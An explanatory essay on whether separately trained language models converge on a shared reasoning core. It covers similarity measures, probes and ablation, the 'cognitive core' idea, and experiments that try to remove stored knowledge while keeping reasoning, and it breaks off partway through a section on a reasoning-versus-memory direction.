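# Do independently trained AI models converge on one form of reasoning?

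## How two trained models can be compared

It is an open question whether independently trained neural networks, the programs behind today's language models, converge on one form of reasoning. Two models that start from different random numbers, and perhaps learn from different text, may reach the same answers by the same steps or by different ones.

Whether two trained models reason in the same way depends on what "the same" means. Their weights differ even when one laboratory trains the same design twice on the same data. Researchers therefore have to decide which differences matter and find measures that the rest do not affect.

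### What a training run produces

A language model is a neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic operations. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the results, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The list of numbers that a layer computes at one input position is the *hidden state* at that layer and position, and each entry is the activation of one neuron. After the last layer, the model turns the final hidden state into a score for every token that could come next.

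The weights hold what the model has learned, and they start as random numbers. Training repeatedly feeds in text, checks the score the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised that score. A *training run* is one complete training of a network from its own random starting weights.

Two training runs on the same data end with different weights partly because the task doesn't determine which neuron performs which function. Swapping two neurons in one layer, and swapping the next layer's weights to match, leaves every output unchanged. A layer with ten neurons has 3,628,800 such orderings, and the random initial weights determine which one a run ends up with.

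Reordering is only one case of a wider freedom, which is easiest to see in a network with two layers and no nonlinear step. Write the weights of the two layers as tables of numbers (matrices) $W_1$ and $W_2$. The hidden state for an input $x$ is $W_1x$, and the output is $W_2W_1x$. For any matrix $A$ that has an inverse,

$$W_2W_1 = (W_2A^{-1})(AW_1),$$

because $A^{-1}$ and $A$ cancel. The matrix $A$ may reorder the neurons, rotate the hidden space, stretch it or mix its axes. The hidden states change, and the output does not. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, took a random walk through the weights of such a network and showed that its hidden states can drift continuously while its output stays put.

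A small case with numbers will be useful further on. Let a network add two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. One version passes both inputs through to the hidden layer unchanged, so that its hidden state is $(x_1, x_2)$, and then adds them with the output weights $(1, 1)$. Call it the late adder. Now take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The hidden state becomes $(x_1+x_2,\ x_2)$ and the output weights become $(1, 0)$, which gives a second model, the early adder. For the inputs 3 and 5, the late adder's hidden state is $(3, 5)$ and the early adder's is $(8, 5)$, but both output 8.

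The nonlinear steps in real networks remove some of this freedom. Neurons can still be reordered without changing what the network computes, but a rotation generally does change it if the next step applies a function to each neuron separately, because that function depends on where the axes lie. Enough freedom still remains to make a direct comparison of weights nearly useless.

### Function, algorithm, representation

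Two models can agree at three levels, and much confusion about convergence comes from taking evidence at one level as evidence for another.

Multiplication by hand shows how functions, algorithms and representations differ. To work out 13 × 24, most people learned to multiply 13 by 4 and by 20, then add the results to get 52 + 260 = 312. An older method uses doubling and addition. Doubling 24 repeatedly gives 48, 96 and 192, which are 2, 4 and 8 times 24. Since 13 = 1 + 4 + 8, the answer is 24 + 96 + 192 = 312. Both methods compute the same *function*, meaning that they give the same output for every input, but they are different *algorithms* because their steps differ. Someone could also carry out the doubling method in either decimal or binary digits, using the same algorithm on a different *representation* of the numbers.

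In a neural network, the function is the map from inputs to outputs, and the representation is how the hidden states arrange the inputs. The algorithm is the sequence of operations that leads from one hidden state to the next and finally to the answer. The early adder and the late adder have the same function but different representations. Their algorithms arguably differ too, since they add at different stages.

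Agreement between two models at one level only weakly constrains how similar they are at others. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of the available measures, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out that if two models give clearly different outputs, their hidden states must differ at some layer, unless the difference arises entirely in the final layer. But two models with the same outputs may have quite different hidden states. They also warn that two models may agree on a test set only because its inputs are easy, and then disagree on unfamiliar ones.

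Braun and colleagues took a task in which a network must learn where each item sits in a hierarchy, and found weights that solve it perfectly even though the items' hidden states, plotted as points, trace the outline of an elephant, which has nothing to do with the hierarchy. Conversely, the same representation can support different computations. If the late adder's hidden layer stays the same but its output weights change from $(1, 1)$ to $(1, -1)$, the network subtracts instead of adding.

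Ordinary training is unlikely to produce arbitrary representations, though. Braun and colleagues prove that if a two-layer linear network solves its task with the smallest possible weights, the training data alone determine how similar any two inputs are in its hidden layer. They also show that a network needs this task-specific representation if it must keep working when noise disturbs its weights, but not if it must only resist noisy inputs or perform well on new data. So when two training runs produce similar representations, the cause is probably some pressure in training beyond the need to get the answers right. The proofs cover only linear networks, but simulations suggest that the same holds in nonlinear ones.

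A network's design, or architecture, also affects how similar it appears to other networks. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, on three small tasks. Under two common similarity measures, networks that had learned the same task clustered by architecture.

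### Two scores for hidden states

To compare representations, researchers feed the same $n$ inputs to both models and record the hidden states at a chosen layer. This gives a table $X$ for one model and a table $Y$ for the other, with one row per input and one column per neuron. The rows match because the inputs are the same, but the tables may have different numbers of columns, and no column of $X$ corresponds to any particular column of $Y$. Most measures therefore compare how the inputs are positioned relative to one another within each model.

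One widely used score is *centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for this purpose. After subtracting each column's average from that column, its simplest version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert M\rVert_F$ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $M$. There is an easier way to think about it. For each model, compute the dot product of every input's hidden state with every other's (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up). The result is a table of pairwise similarities. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is read as one long list. It runs from 0 to 1, and it equals 1 when the two tables are proportional.

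In one model, the hidden states of four inputs might be the corners of a rectangle: P = (2, 1), Q = (2, −1), R = (−2, 1) and S = (−2, −1). The dot products of P with P, Q, R and S are 5, 3, −3 and −5. In a second model, the same inputs might form the same rectangle rotated by 90 degrees, with P at (−1, 2) and Q at (1, 2). The rotation leaves every dot product unchanged, so CKA between the two models is exactly 1.

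Now distort the rectangle by stretching it vertically to four times its height, so that P becomes (2, 4). The dot products for P turn into 20, −12, 12 and −20. The rows for Q, R and S hold the same numbers in another order, so one row is enough to find the cosine:

$$\frac{5\cdot20+3\cdot(-12)+(-3)\cdot12+(-5)\cdot(-20)}{\sqrt{68}\,\sqrt{1088}}=\frac{128}{272}\approx0.47.$$

The other score that matters here, *mutual nearest neighbours*, looks only at which inputs lie close together. For each input $i$, find its $k$ closest inputs in one model, $N_k^X(i)$, and its $k$ closest in the other, $N_k^Y(i)$. The score is the average share that the two sets have in common:

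$$m_k(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lvert N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)\rvert}{k}.$$

In practice, "closest" usually means the smallest angle between hidden states. The rectangle's corners are all equally far from the centre, so angle and distance give the same neighbours. With $k=1$, P's nearest neighbour is Q, at distance 2, and R's is S. Rotation leaves every point's nearest neighbour the same, so the score is 1. After the fourfold stretch, P is 8 away from Q but still 4 from R, so R becomes its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbours of the other three points also change, so the score is 0.

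The two scores respond differently to milder stretches. The last column gives the result of canonical correlation analysis (CCA). This older method finds the weighted sums of neurons in each model that correlate best with those in the other, then averages the correlations.

| Copy of the rectangle | CKA | Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 1 | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated by 90 degrees | 1 | 1 | 1 |
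| Stretched 1.9 times | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
| Stretched 2.1 times | 0.83 | 0 | 1 |
| Stretched 4 times | 0.47 | 0 | 1 |

As the rectangle stretches, CKA falls gradually and CCA does not change. Mutual nearest neighbours stays at 1 until the rectangle becomes taller than it is wide, then drops to 0. With thousands of inputs, the drop is less abrupt because the neighbours do not all switch at once.

Which measure is right depends on what should count as a difference. CCA ignores stretching, which is defensible because the next layer can undo any stretch by dividing by the same factor, so the stretch need not alter what the network computes. Kornblith and colleagues give two replies. The practical one is that any measure that ignores stretching in this way gives the same score to every pair of representations with at least as many neurons as there are inputs, provided that the hidden states of those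 inputs are linearly independent. The deeper one is that training is itself sensitive to stretching. Networks from different random starts tend to agree on which directions in the hidden space carry the most variation, and a measure that ignores scale misses this agreement. Ignoring rotations is easier to justify, because in the standard setting a rotated starting point is as likely as the original one.

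The choice between CKA and mutual nearest neighbours is harder to settle. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which proposes that capable models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend. They switched to nearest neighbours because they considered CKA too strict, since the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not be worth getting right. That is a fair point about unrelated items, but it means they chose the measure after a first look at the results. The neighbour score also depends on $k$. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) notes that the score automatically rises to 1 as $k$ approaches the number of inputs. For the rectangle, $k=3$ would give a perfect score wherever the points moved. Even at $k=1$, two unrelated layouts of four points would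 agree a third of the time by luck, which is the *chance level* for that case.

Both scores describe how inputs are laid out at one layer. They don't measure the operations that lead from one layer to the next, so a high score is evidence about the models' representations and, at best, a hint about their algorithms.

### Stitching, probes and ablation

*Model stitching* comes closer to testing whether one model can use what another has computed. A researcher connects the early layers of one model to the late layers of another, trains only a simple linear connection between them, and checks whether the combined model still performs well. If it does, the late layers can use the early layers' output. The stretched rectangle would pass this test because the connection can learn to undo the stretching.

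A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's hidden states to predict a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, without changing the model. It computes $\hat y = g(Wh+b)$, where $h$ is the hidden state, $W$ and $b$ are the probe's weights, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the hidden states contain information about the property.

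A probe can recover information that the model does not use. In the early adder, with hidden state $(x_1+x_2,\ x_2)$, a probe recovers $x_2$ perfectly from the second neuron, but the output weights are $(1, 0)$, so that neuron is multiplied by zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internals, notes that a large model's hidden state can likewise contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a similar result in language models, whose hidden states encode which of two events caused the other even though their yes-or-no answers fail to express it.

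The usual way to check is *ablation*, which means removing part of a model's hidden state or circuitry to see whether the behaviour depends on it. A probe finds $x_2$ in both the early adder and the late adder, but zeroing the second neuron changes only the late adder's output, from $x_1+x_2$ to $x_1$.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, ran this comparison on small transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The task was to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could recover how deeply nested each position was. In the harder versions of the task, predicted and true depth correlated at about 0.67, but removing the directions that carried depth had no effect on accuracy. They then blocked a single attention link, the route by which a closing bracket picks up information from its matching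 opener. Accuracy on distant pairs fell by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 when they blocked a random link. However, depth seemed to play a part in determining where that link should point, according to further interventions.

A null result from ablation doesn't show that a model can do without the deleted information, because the model may hold another copy of it. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates this with a hidden state that stores the same value $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$. If a probe relies on the first copy, ablation deletes only that copy and leaves $(0, y)$, so a newly trained probe can recover $y$ from the second. In small sequence models, a new probe recovered the deleted information in every case that Jiang checked. When Jiang instead kept removing directions until no linear probe could beat guessing, the accuracy of two pretrained models fell by a relative 71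 and 89 percent, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by under 3 percent. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a retrained probe still identified the language more than 99.7 percent of the time after ablation of the directions that distinguish one human language from another.

Probe directions can still affect behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed a single direction that a probe had found in one language model, and the model's behaviour flipped on 18.1 percent of the test statements. Removing a handful of randomly chosen features flipped it on 0.7 percent.

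## The hypothesis and the four claims inside it

The strong form of the hypothesis is that removing a language model's factual knowledge would leave a compact reasoning core, and that different training runs approach the same core. Under this hypothesis, anyone who found the core could write it down in one canonical symbolic form, like the rules of algebra.

The hypothesis combines four claims that different people hold separately. Some of the best-known people associated with it have argued only for the first claim.

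### Where the parts come from

The wish for a symbolic form is by far the oldest part of the hypothesis. In the seventeenth century, the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz hoped for a universal symbolic language in which people could settle disputes by calculating.

The wish for a reasoning core without the knowledge is recent, and it began largely as a complaint about waste. A model's weights, or parameters, store many facts that aren't needed to answer most questions. On 2 June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a conference that his ideal was "a very tiny model that has superhuman reasoning capabilities". BigDATAwire's *AI Agents To Drive Scientific Discovery Within a Year, Altman Predicts* (2025) reports that the model would run very fast, take in a trillion tokens of input and have access to every tool imaginable, so it wouldn't matter whether it knew the relevant facts. Altman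 called using models as databases "sort of ridiculous", because they are slow, expensive and broken in that role. He also said the tiny model was "not something we're about to ship".

Within days, *A Technique of Pure Reason*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, similarly predicted models that know less than today's chatbots but reason better, and that use search and other tools to look up facts. The main obstacle, which the post acknowledges, is that nobody knows how to train a capable model without also training it to memorise a great deal, since every sentence of training text teaches a little reasoning and a few facts. One commenter suggested supplying the facts needed to predict each stretch of training text alongside the text itself. Storing those facts would then not improve the model's predictions, so its weights might encode ways of reasoning instead.

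Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave the idea its lasting name, the "cognitive core". Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core* (2025) summarises his post of 27 June, which described a model of a few billion parameters that would give up encyclopedic knowledge for capability and run constantly on every personal computer. In *Andrej Karpathy*, an interview that October with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that training on internet text does two unrelated things. It gives the model knowledge, and it makes the model intelligent, because the patterns in the text give rise to small algorithms inside the network. He wants to keep the algorithms and remove much of the knowledge, which he thinks holds models back.

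Karpathy's main example was an unusual routine he had written to keep eight processors in step during training. The coding models he tried kept suggesting the standard routine instead. In his commentary on the interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he has noticed the same habit, but he blames the models' inability to let a correction override their expectations. The anecdote fits both explanations, since a model might have followed Karpathy's instructions better if it had less knowledge, or if it had the same knowledge but handled instructions properly.

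Patel added a calculation that helps explain why someone might expect a model to manage without stored facts. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the version with 70 billion parameters has roughly 0.07 bits of storage per training token. For each token in its input, the model holds about 320 kilobytes of working data, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy therefore calls what a model retains from training a "hazy recollection" and compares the input to working memory. Mowshowitz replies that most training tokens carry little new information, so the compression may be less drastic than it looks. Patel's calculation makes it plausible that a model works better from text in its input than from memory, but it doesn't show whether the model learned to use that text by memorising other text.

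Karpathy guessed that a good core might need a billion parameters. Patel thought it could be far smaller, given how quickly small models have caught up with large old ones. When pressed, Karpathy conceded that a practical model should keep some basic knowledge, because "you can't think in your head" if you have to look everything up. So Karpathy, who coined the term, doesn't ask for a core with no knowledge. He also says in the interview that "we're going to converge on a similar architecture cognitively", but there he is comparing AI systems with brains, not separate training runs with each other.

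A core that memorises little need not be small. Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training models with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps, while repeatedly raising and lowering the size of each adjustment to the weights. Gwern hopes such a model would generalise much as people do and memorise little of its data, but this is only a proposed experiment.

For the convergence of separate models, a popular argument appears in *There Is Only One AI*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum. Every large model, the argument goes, is trying to minimise the same kind of quantity,

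$$L(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}[\log P(x\mid\theta)],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for a piece of training data, and $P(x\mid\theta)$ for the probability that the model gives to that data. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the data. If two models minimise this over largely overlapping data, they should end up in the same place.

The formula doesn't support that much. The weights affect $L$ only through the probabilities that the model produces, so two models with identical probabilities, such as the early adder and the late adder, get identical scores however differently they compute them. Even perfect training would therefore guarantee only that models produce the same probabilities on data like the training data, not that they use the same algorithm. Another user in the thread granted convergence in optimisation and architecture, but denied that this makes the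 systems one intelligence. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues is a more careful claim of convergence, but it is about how models represent things rather than how they reason about them.

### Four claims

Set out in order, the strong hypothesis contains four claims:

1. Separability: reasoning can be separated from knowledge.
2. Convergence: what remains is the same across training runs.
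3. Canonicity: the shared thing has a canonical form.
4. Symbolic form: the canonical form is symbolic, and it covers general reasoning rather than one task.

The strong hypothesis is true only if all four claims are true, so it is less likely than any one of them. If separability has a 70 percent chance of being true, and each later claim has a 70 percent chance given that the earlier ones are true, then the strong hypothesis has about a 24 percent chance.

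Separability depends on distinguishing knowledge from reasoning. *Knowledge* here means facts about the world stored in a model's weights, as opposed to facts supplied in its input. *Reasoning* means deriving an answer from given information by steps that would also work on other information. For example, the problem "Every dax is heavier than every wug. Bo is a dax and Mip is a wug. Which is heavier?" uses invented objects, so no stored fact about them can help. But the model must still know what "heavier" means, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as knowledge or as part of reasoning. Separability is probably best read as a matter of degree, with Karpathy's "basic curriculum" of retained knowledge as one point on the scale.

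Separability could be true and convergence false if each training run produced its own removable core. A steady loss of skill on problems like the one about Bo and Mip as the stored facts disappear would count against separability. A single failed attempt would be weak evidence, because the method may have removed more than facts. Failure with finished models would also not refute the LessWrong commenter, who thought that pure reasoning would have to be designed into training from the start. The case against separability would be stronger if several removal methods failed and models that never learned the facts failed too.

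Convergence adds a comparison between models, and the strong hypothesis requires them to share the same algorithms. Convergence doesn't depend on separability, because two models might add numbers in the same way even if nobody could separate that procedure from the facts around it. Training runs that solve a task equally well by different methods would be evidence against convergence, provided that interventions on the hidden states confirmed the difference. If the runs always used one of two or three methods, the weaker claim that reasoning comes in a few standard forms would survive.

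A *canonical form* is a single standard representative chosen for each set of equivalent objects, so that two objects are equivalent exactly when their forms match. The canonical form of a fraction is the fraction in lowest terms, so anyone can check that 2/4, 3/6 and 50/100 are equal by reducing each to 1/2. Convergence would mean that the cores of different models are equivalent. Canonicity adds the claim that there is a standard way to write down what they have in common, so that anyone could recognise it. Models that had learned different algorithms could still have canonical forms, but those forms would not match.

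The evidence against canonicity would be mostly mathematical. For example, a proof that no procedure can reduce every core to its standard form would be a serious problem for anyone hoping to use such a procedure. "Equivalent" can also mean several things, and we have to choose a meaning before we can say whether canonicity holds. The early adder and the late adder are equivalent and should share a form if only outputs matter, but not if the order of the steps matters.

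The last claim adds a format and a scope. *Symbolic* means made of variables and rules that apply whatever values the variables take. For example, "If A is taller than B, and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C" works for people, trees and buildings. A core could be shared and have a canonical form without being symbolic. To find the hour five hours after nine o'clock, a person can move a clock's hour hand forward five hours and read off two, and a network might do something similar with positions and rotations. One model could also reason symbolically while others don't. As for scope, a symbolic rule that every model uses to close brackets would be interesting but far from general reasoning.

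If a model's accuracy on a fixed pattern of inference changed when only the names or the subject changed, that would count against a symbolic core. This evidence would not be conclusive, because a model that applies rules perfectly could still misread an unfamiliar sentence before applying the rule. The strongest evidence against generality would be separate mechanisms for each kind of task, with no part common to all of them.

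Altman, Karpathy and *A Technique of Pure Reason* argue for versions of separability, mainly as something to build. The forum thread argues for convergence. Leibniz wanted a symbolic language for reasoning in general, and his proposal doesn't address whether trained models converge.

### Why the argument seems plausible

The hypothesis is appealing partly because valid inference is the same for everyone. If all whales are mammals and all mammals breathe air, then all whales breathe air, and any two models that reason correctly must accept this. They can still reach the conclusion by different algorithms, so their agreement doesn't show that they contain the same logic. Suppose that rain always cancels the match, and the match is on. Two people can work out that it isn't raining in different ways. One lists the four combinations of rain or no rain and match or no match, then crosses out those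 that break a premise until only "no rain, match on" is left. The other assumes that it is raining, sees that the match would then be off, and drops the assumption.

Another intuition is that hard tasks have few correct algorithms. A model can pass an easy test with tricks such as memorising the answers, but it can't memorise the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, because there are about 81 billion billion ordered pairs. As tasks get harder, fewer tricks work, and perhaps only one method remains. But some tasks may always have more than one. The doubling method of multiplication and the digit-by-digit method both work for numbers of any length, so making the numbers longer would not rule out either. Real models also make mistakes on hard tasks. There are many more ways to be right 95 percent of the time than to be right always, so two models with the same high score may be using different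 approximations.

The remaining intuition is that training favours simple solutions. Karpathy says that people are bad at memorising, which forces them to look for general patterns. A network with limited capacity, or one that training pushes towards small weights, might be forced to do the same, and if there is only one simplest solution, every training run should move towards it. Braun and colleagues proved something close to this for the hidden-layer similarities of two-layer linear networks. However, large language models are under much less pressure to find general patterns. Karpathy points out that they can memorise a random string after seeing it once or twice. The simplest solution also depends on the network's design, so it could differ between two architectures.

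Another doubt is whether the simplest way to reason leaves out facts. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, Goedecke traces the idea of a cognitive core back to at least 2024 and takes its appeal seriously. He notes that GPT-3, with about 175 billion parameters, scored around 44 percent on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, whereas a much later model 58 times smaller scores about 65 percent. But that exam mixes general knowledge with mathematics and language, so the gain can't show that reasoning was separated from knowledge. Goedecke worries that people learn techniques of reasoning from concrete examples, and that those examples may be "load-bearing", so that removing them would remove the technique too. Mowshowitz goes further and predicts that "the cognitive core hypothesis is wrong". He thinks a version of himself that was equally clever but knew far less would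 "effectively be kind of dumb".

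## Whether knowledge can be removed and reasoning kept

Neuropsychologists have long studied a similar question about the brain. If a stroke patient can no longer name objects but still understands sentences, the two abilities might depend on different parts of the brain. Or naming might be more fragile, so that any damage would affect it first. Fragility becomes a poor explanation if another patient names objects easily but can't understand sentences. This pair of opposite patterns is called a *double dissociation*.

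Showing a double dissociation between knowledge and reasoning in a language model requires two ablations, one that harms recall of stored facts but spares reasoning, and one that does the reverse. Only one of these results is weaker evidence. Suppose an edit lowers a model's recall from 80 to 50 percent and leaves its reasoning at 80. Random noise in the weights might do the same if recall depends on more precise weight values than reasoning does.

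Even a double dissociation does not show that recall and reasoning are fully separate. Each could have some part of its own and share everything else, just as a car's headlights and wipers can fail independently but both stop when the battery dies. Karpathy's cognitive core requires more separation than that, because reasoning would have to keep working after most of the stored facts were removed.

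### Facts that serve as steps

The capital of Peru is clearly knowledge, but the times tables are harder to classify. To work out 47 × 8, most people multiply 7 by 8 and 40 by 8, then add 56 and 320. The procedure works for other numbers too, which makes it reasoning, but it relies on the memorised fact that 7 × 8 = 56. Someone who forgot that fact could add up seven eights instead. A language model that lost it might not be able to do the extra steps without writing them out, because it has a fixed number of layers to compute each token.

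Knowing that a proof technique exists is a similar case. Mathematical induction proves a claim about every whole number from 1 upwards by showing that it is true of 1 and that, if it is true of any number, it is true of the next. Someone who had never heard of induction could probably check such a proof line by line but would be unlikely to think of trying one, so lacking what looks like a fact leads to a failure to reason.

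Everyday problems also depend on unstated premises. To predict what will happen to a tub of ice cream left on a car's dashboard from noon to three in July, one must know that ice cream melts and that parked cars get hot. A model without this kind of knowledge would fail at most ordinary problems even if its ability to infer were intact.

One test for such cases is to put the missing item back in the prompt. If a model that has lost its times tables multiplies correctly when the prompt includes them, it lost the facts but kept the procedure. If it still fails, the edit probably damaged the procedure as well. This test works less well for common sense, because nobody can list all the background knowledge needed to understand an ordinary story.

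### Removing weights that few inputs need

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed memorised material from a trained language model without specifying which facts to delete. Their method ranks parts of the weights by *curvature*. Training reduces the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Curvature is high in directions where a small change to the trained weights makes the loss rise steeply, and low in flat directions, where the loss barely changes.

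Each memorised passage depends on high-curvature directions, since a slight change to the weights can make a model lose a passage that it has stored word for word. But different passages depend on different directions, so their effects mostly disappear in an average over many texts. If a model has memorised one of 1,000 texts, the curvature in the direction that stores it might be 100 for that text and 0 for the others, for an average of 0.1. In a direction that all the texts depend on a little, the curvature might be 1 for every text, so the average is also 1, ten times as high.

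A full table of curvatures for a model with seven billion weights would have about 49 billion billion entries, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. For a table of weights $W$, they recorded the inputs $a$ that flow into it and the gradients $g$ at its output, which measure how the loss would respond if that output changed. Averaging over about 20 million tokens gave two matrices:

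$$A=\mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}],\qquad G=\mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}].$$

The eigenvectors $v_j$ of $A$ are patterns in the inputs, and the eigenvalue $\mu_j$ measures how strongly $v_j$ appears in the data. The eigenvectors $u_i$ of $G$ are patterns in the output, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ measures how sensitive the loss is to $u_i$. Each pair of an input pattern and an output pattern defines one component of the weights, which maps $v_j$ to $u_i$ and has approximate curvature $\lambda_i\mu_j$. A component therefore ranks high if its input pattern appears strongly in the data and the loss is sensitive to its output pattern.

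The edit keeps the highest-ranked components until they make up a chosen share of the total curvature, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if the eigenvalues are 9 and 1 for the outputs and 8 and 2 for the inputs, the four products are 72, 18, 8 and 2. The largest product is 72 percent of the total, so a 60 percent threshold would set the other three components to zero.

The cleanest evidence that low-curvature components hold memorised material comes from an image classifier. Merullo and colleagues gave random labels to 10 percent of its training images, which it could learn only by memorising. After the edit, the classifier reproduced 3.5 percent of these labels, down from 81.6 percent, and gave the true label for 66.5 percent of the mislabelled images, up from 10.5 percent.

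They used the 60 percent threshold on the language model, OLMo-2 7B, which is open and has about seven billion weights. In layers 23, 24 and 25, they edited two of the three weight tables in the feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each position separately. Before the edit, the model could complete nearly all of a set of passages it had memorised from its training data. Afterwards it completed 3.4 percent of them exactly, and 16.1 percent of a separate set of famous quotations.

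The effect on other tasks varied widely. The model kept 74 to 86 percent of its former accuracy on closed-book questions, which it has to answer from memory, and 66 to 74 percent on mathematics. It kept 93 to 99 percent on open-book questions, where the prompt contains a relevant source. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, closed-book accuracy fell from 78.0 to 64.8 percent, but accuracy with the relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt fell only from 76.0 to 72.0 percent. So the edited model could still use many facts it could no longer recall, as long as the prompt supplied them.

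Logical reasoning held up best overall, at 95 to 106 percent of its former level, but the individual results are more mixed. The table below shows tasks from BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult problems for language models. The last column gives the score a model would get by guessing at random.

| Task | Before edit (%) | After edit (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 50 |
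| Working out who is lying | 82.4 | 82.8 | 50 |
| Putting three objects in order from clues | 56.4 | 60.8 | 33 |
| Putting five objects in order from clues | 40.4 | 40.4 | 20 |
| Putting seven objects in order from clues | 32.8 | 30.4 | 14 |
| Judging whether an argument is valid | 54.0 | 52.0 | 50 |
| Tracking three objects as people swap them | 34.8 | 37.2 | 33 |
| Deciding whether a route returns to its start | 70.8 | 62.4 | 50 |
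| Counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 | near 0 |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 29.2 | 11.6 | near 0 |

The ordering puzzles are the best evidence that some reasoning survived, because the model scored well above chance both before and after the edit. Judging arguments and tracking swapped objects are much weaker evidence, because the original model could barely do these tasks and its scores had little room to fall.

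Higher scores don't necessarily mean better reasoning either. Merullo and colleagues give the true-or-false problem "False or not (True) and False" as an example of improvement. The original model answered "True", and the edited model correctly answered "False". But the edited model made two mistakes that happened to lead to the right answer. It grouped the expression wrongly, then evaluated "False or not (True)" as true, when it is false.

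The errors in arithmetic were more specific. In a word problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model followed the same steps as the original and found that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but added these to get 220 instead of 260. Counting objects and retracing a route also require keeping a running total, which may explain why scores on those tasks fell too.

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for why arithmetic might have low curvature. A model of this size may have memorised many sums, as people memorise times tables, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that few other tasks use. They measured curvature on ordinary training text, most of which contains no sums, so even a general procedure for addition could rank low. The results for facts also fit the idea that what the text rarely needs ranks low. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest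 city, changed little, but accuracy on the rarest, such as the head of a company, fell by 78 percent.

The method therefore seems to separate widely used weights from rarely used ones. That distinction overlaps with the one between reasoning and knowledge, but the edit damaged addition, which counts as reasoning under the definition used here. Giving the edited model an addition table would help to show whether it had lost memorized sums or the ability to add.

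General damage is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. A rival method, trained to erase particular memorised passages, harmed the model's prediction of ordinary text slightly more, but left closed-book accuracy on TriviaQA at 76.6 percent and did much less harm to mathematics. However, the dissociation goes only one way, as Merullo and colleagues did not report an edit that destroys logic and spares recall. Removing the high-curvature components would probably not do this, since recall presumably needs these widely shared weights too.

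### Ablations in both directions

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, attempted ablations in both directions. They used 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions, and looked for layers, attention heads (units that move information between positions in the text) and neurons in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that were more active on one kind than the other. Some of the reasoning questions were puzzles from linguistics olympiads. A typical puzzle gives a few sentences in Chickasaw, a Native American language, with English translations, and asks for new sentences in Chickasaw. The model is unlikely to have memorised the answers, so it has to work out the grammar from the examples.

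The results have the form of a double dissociation:

| Parts disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall parts | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning parts | −3% | −14% |
| Random parts of equal size | −2% | −2% |

However, there were 30 questions of each kind, so a drop of 15 percentage points is four or five questions. Most recall and most reasoning also remained after the ablation meant to disrupt them.

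The questions may also fail to separate reasoning from recall. Besides the puzzles, Fartale and colleagues generated pairs of recall and reasoning questions from the same facts. One reasoning question states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. A model can answer it from memory without using either premise. Chickasaw puzzles also differ from questions about capitals in vocabulary and format, so some of the parts that seemed to specialise in reasoning might instead respond to unfamiliar words.

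The paper is also inconsistent about where the two abilities are located. It places recall mostly in the early and middle layers and reasoning in the deeper ones. But in its list of layers that specialised consistently, the reasoning layers are 1, 2 and 18, while 15 recall layers are spread between 3 and 25. According to the abstract, the same pattern holds for the Llama 3 and Mistral families, but the experimental setup describes only the Qwen model, and the conclusion leaves Llama and Mistral to future work. The experiment has the right design for testing separability, but it is too small to settle much.

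### Switches for reasoning

Instead of removing anything, a researcher can try to push a model towards reasoning or towards recall. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in the hidden states that does this. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question, averaged it over reasoning questions and over memory questions, and subtracted one average from the other:

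$$r=\bar h_{\text{reasoning}}-\bar h_{\text{memory}}.$$

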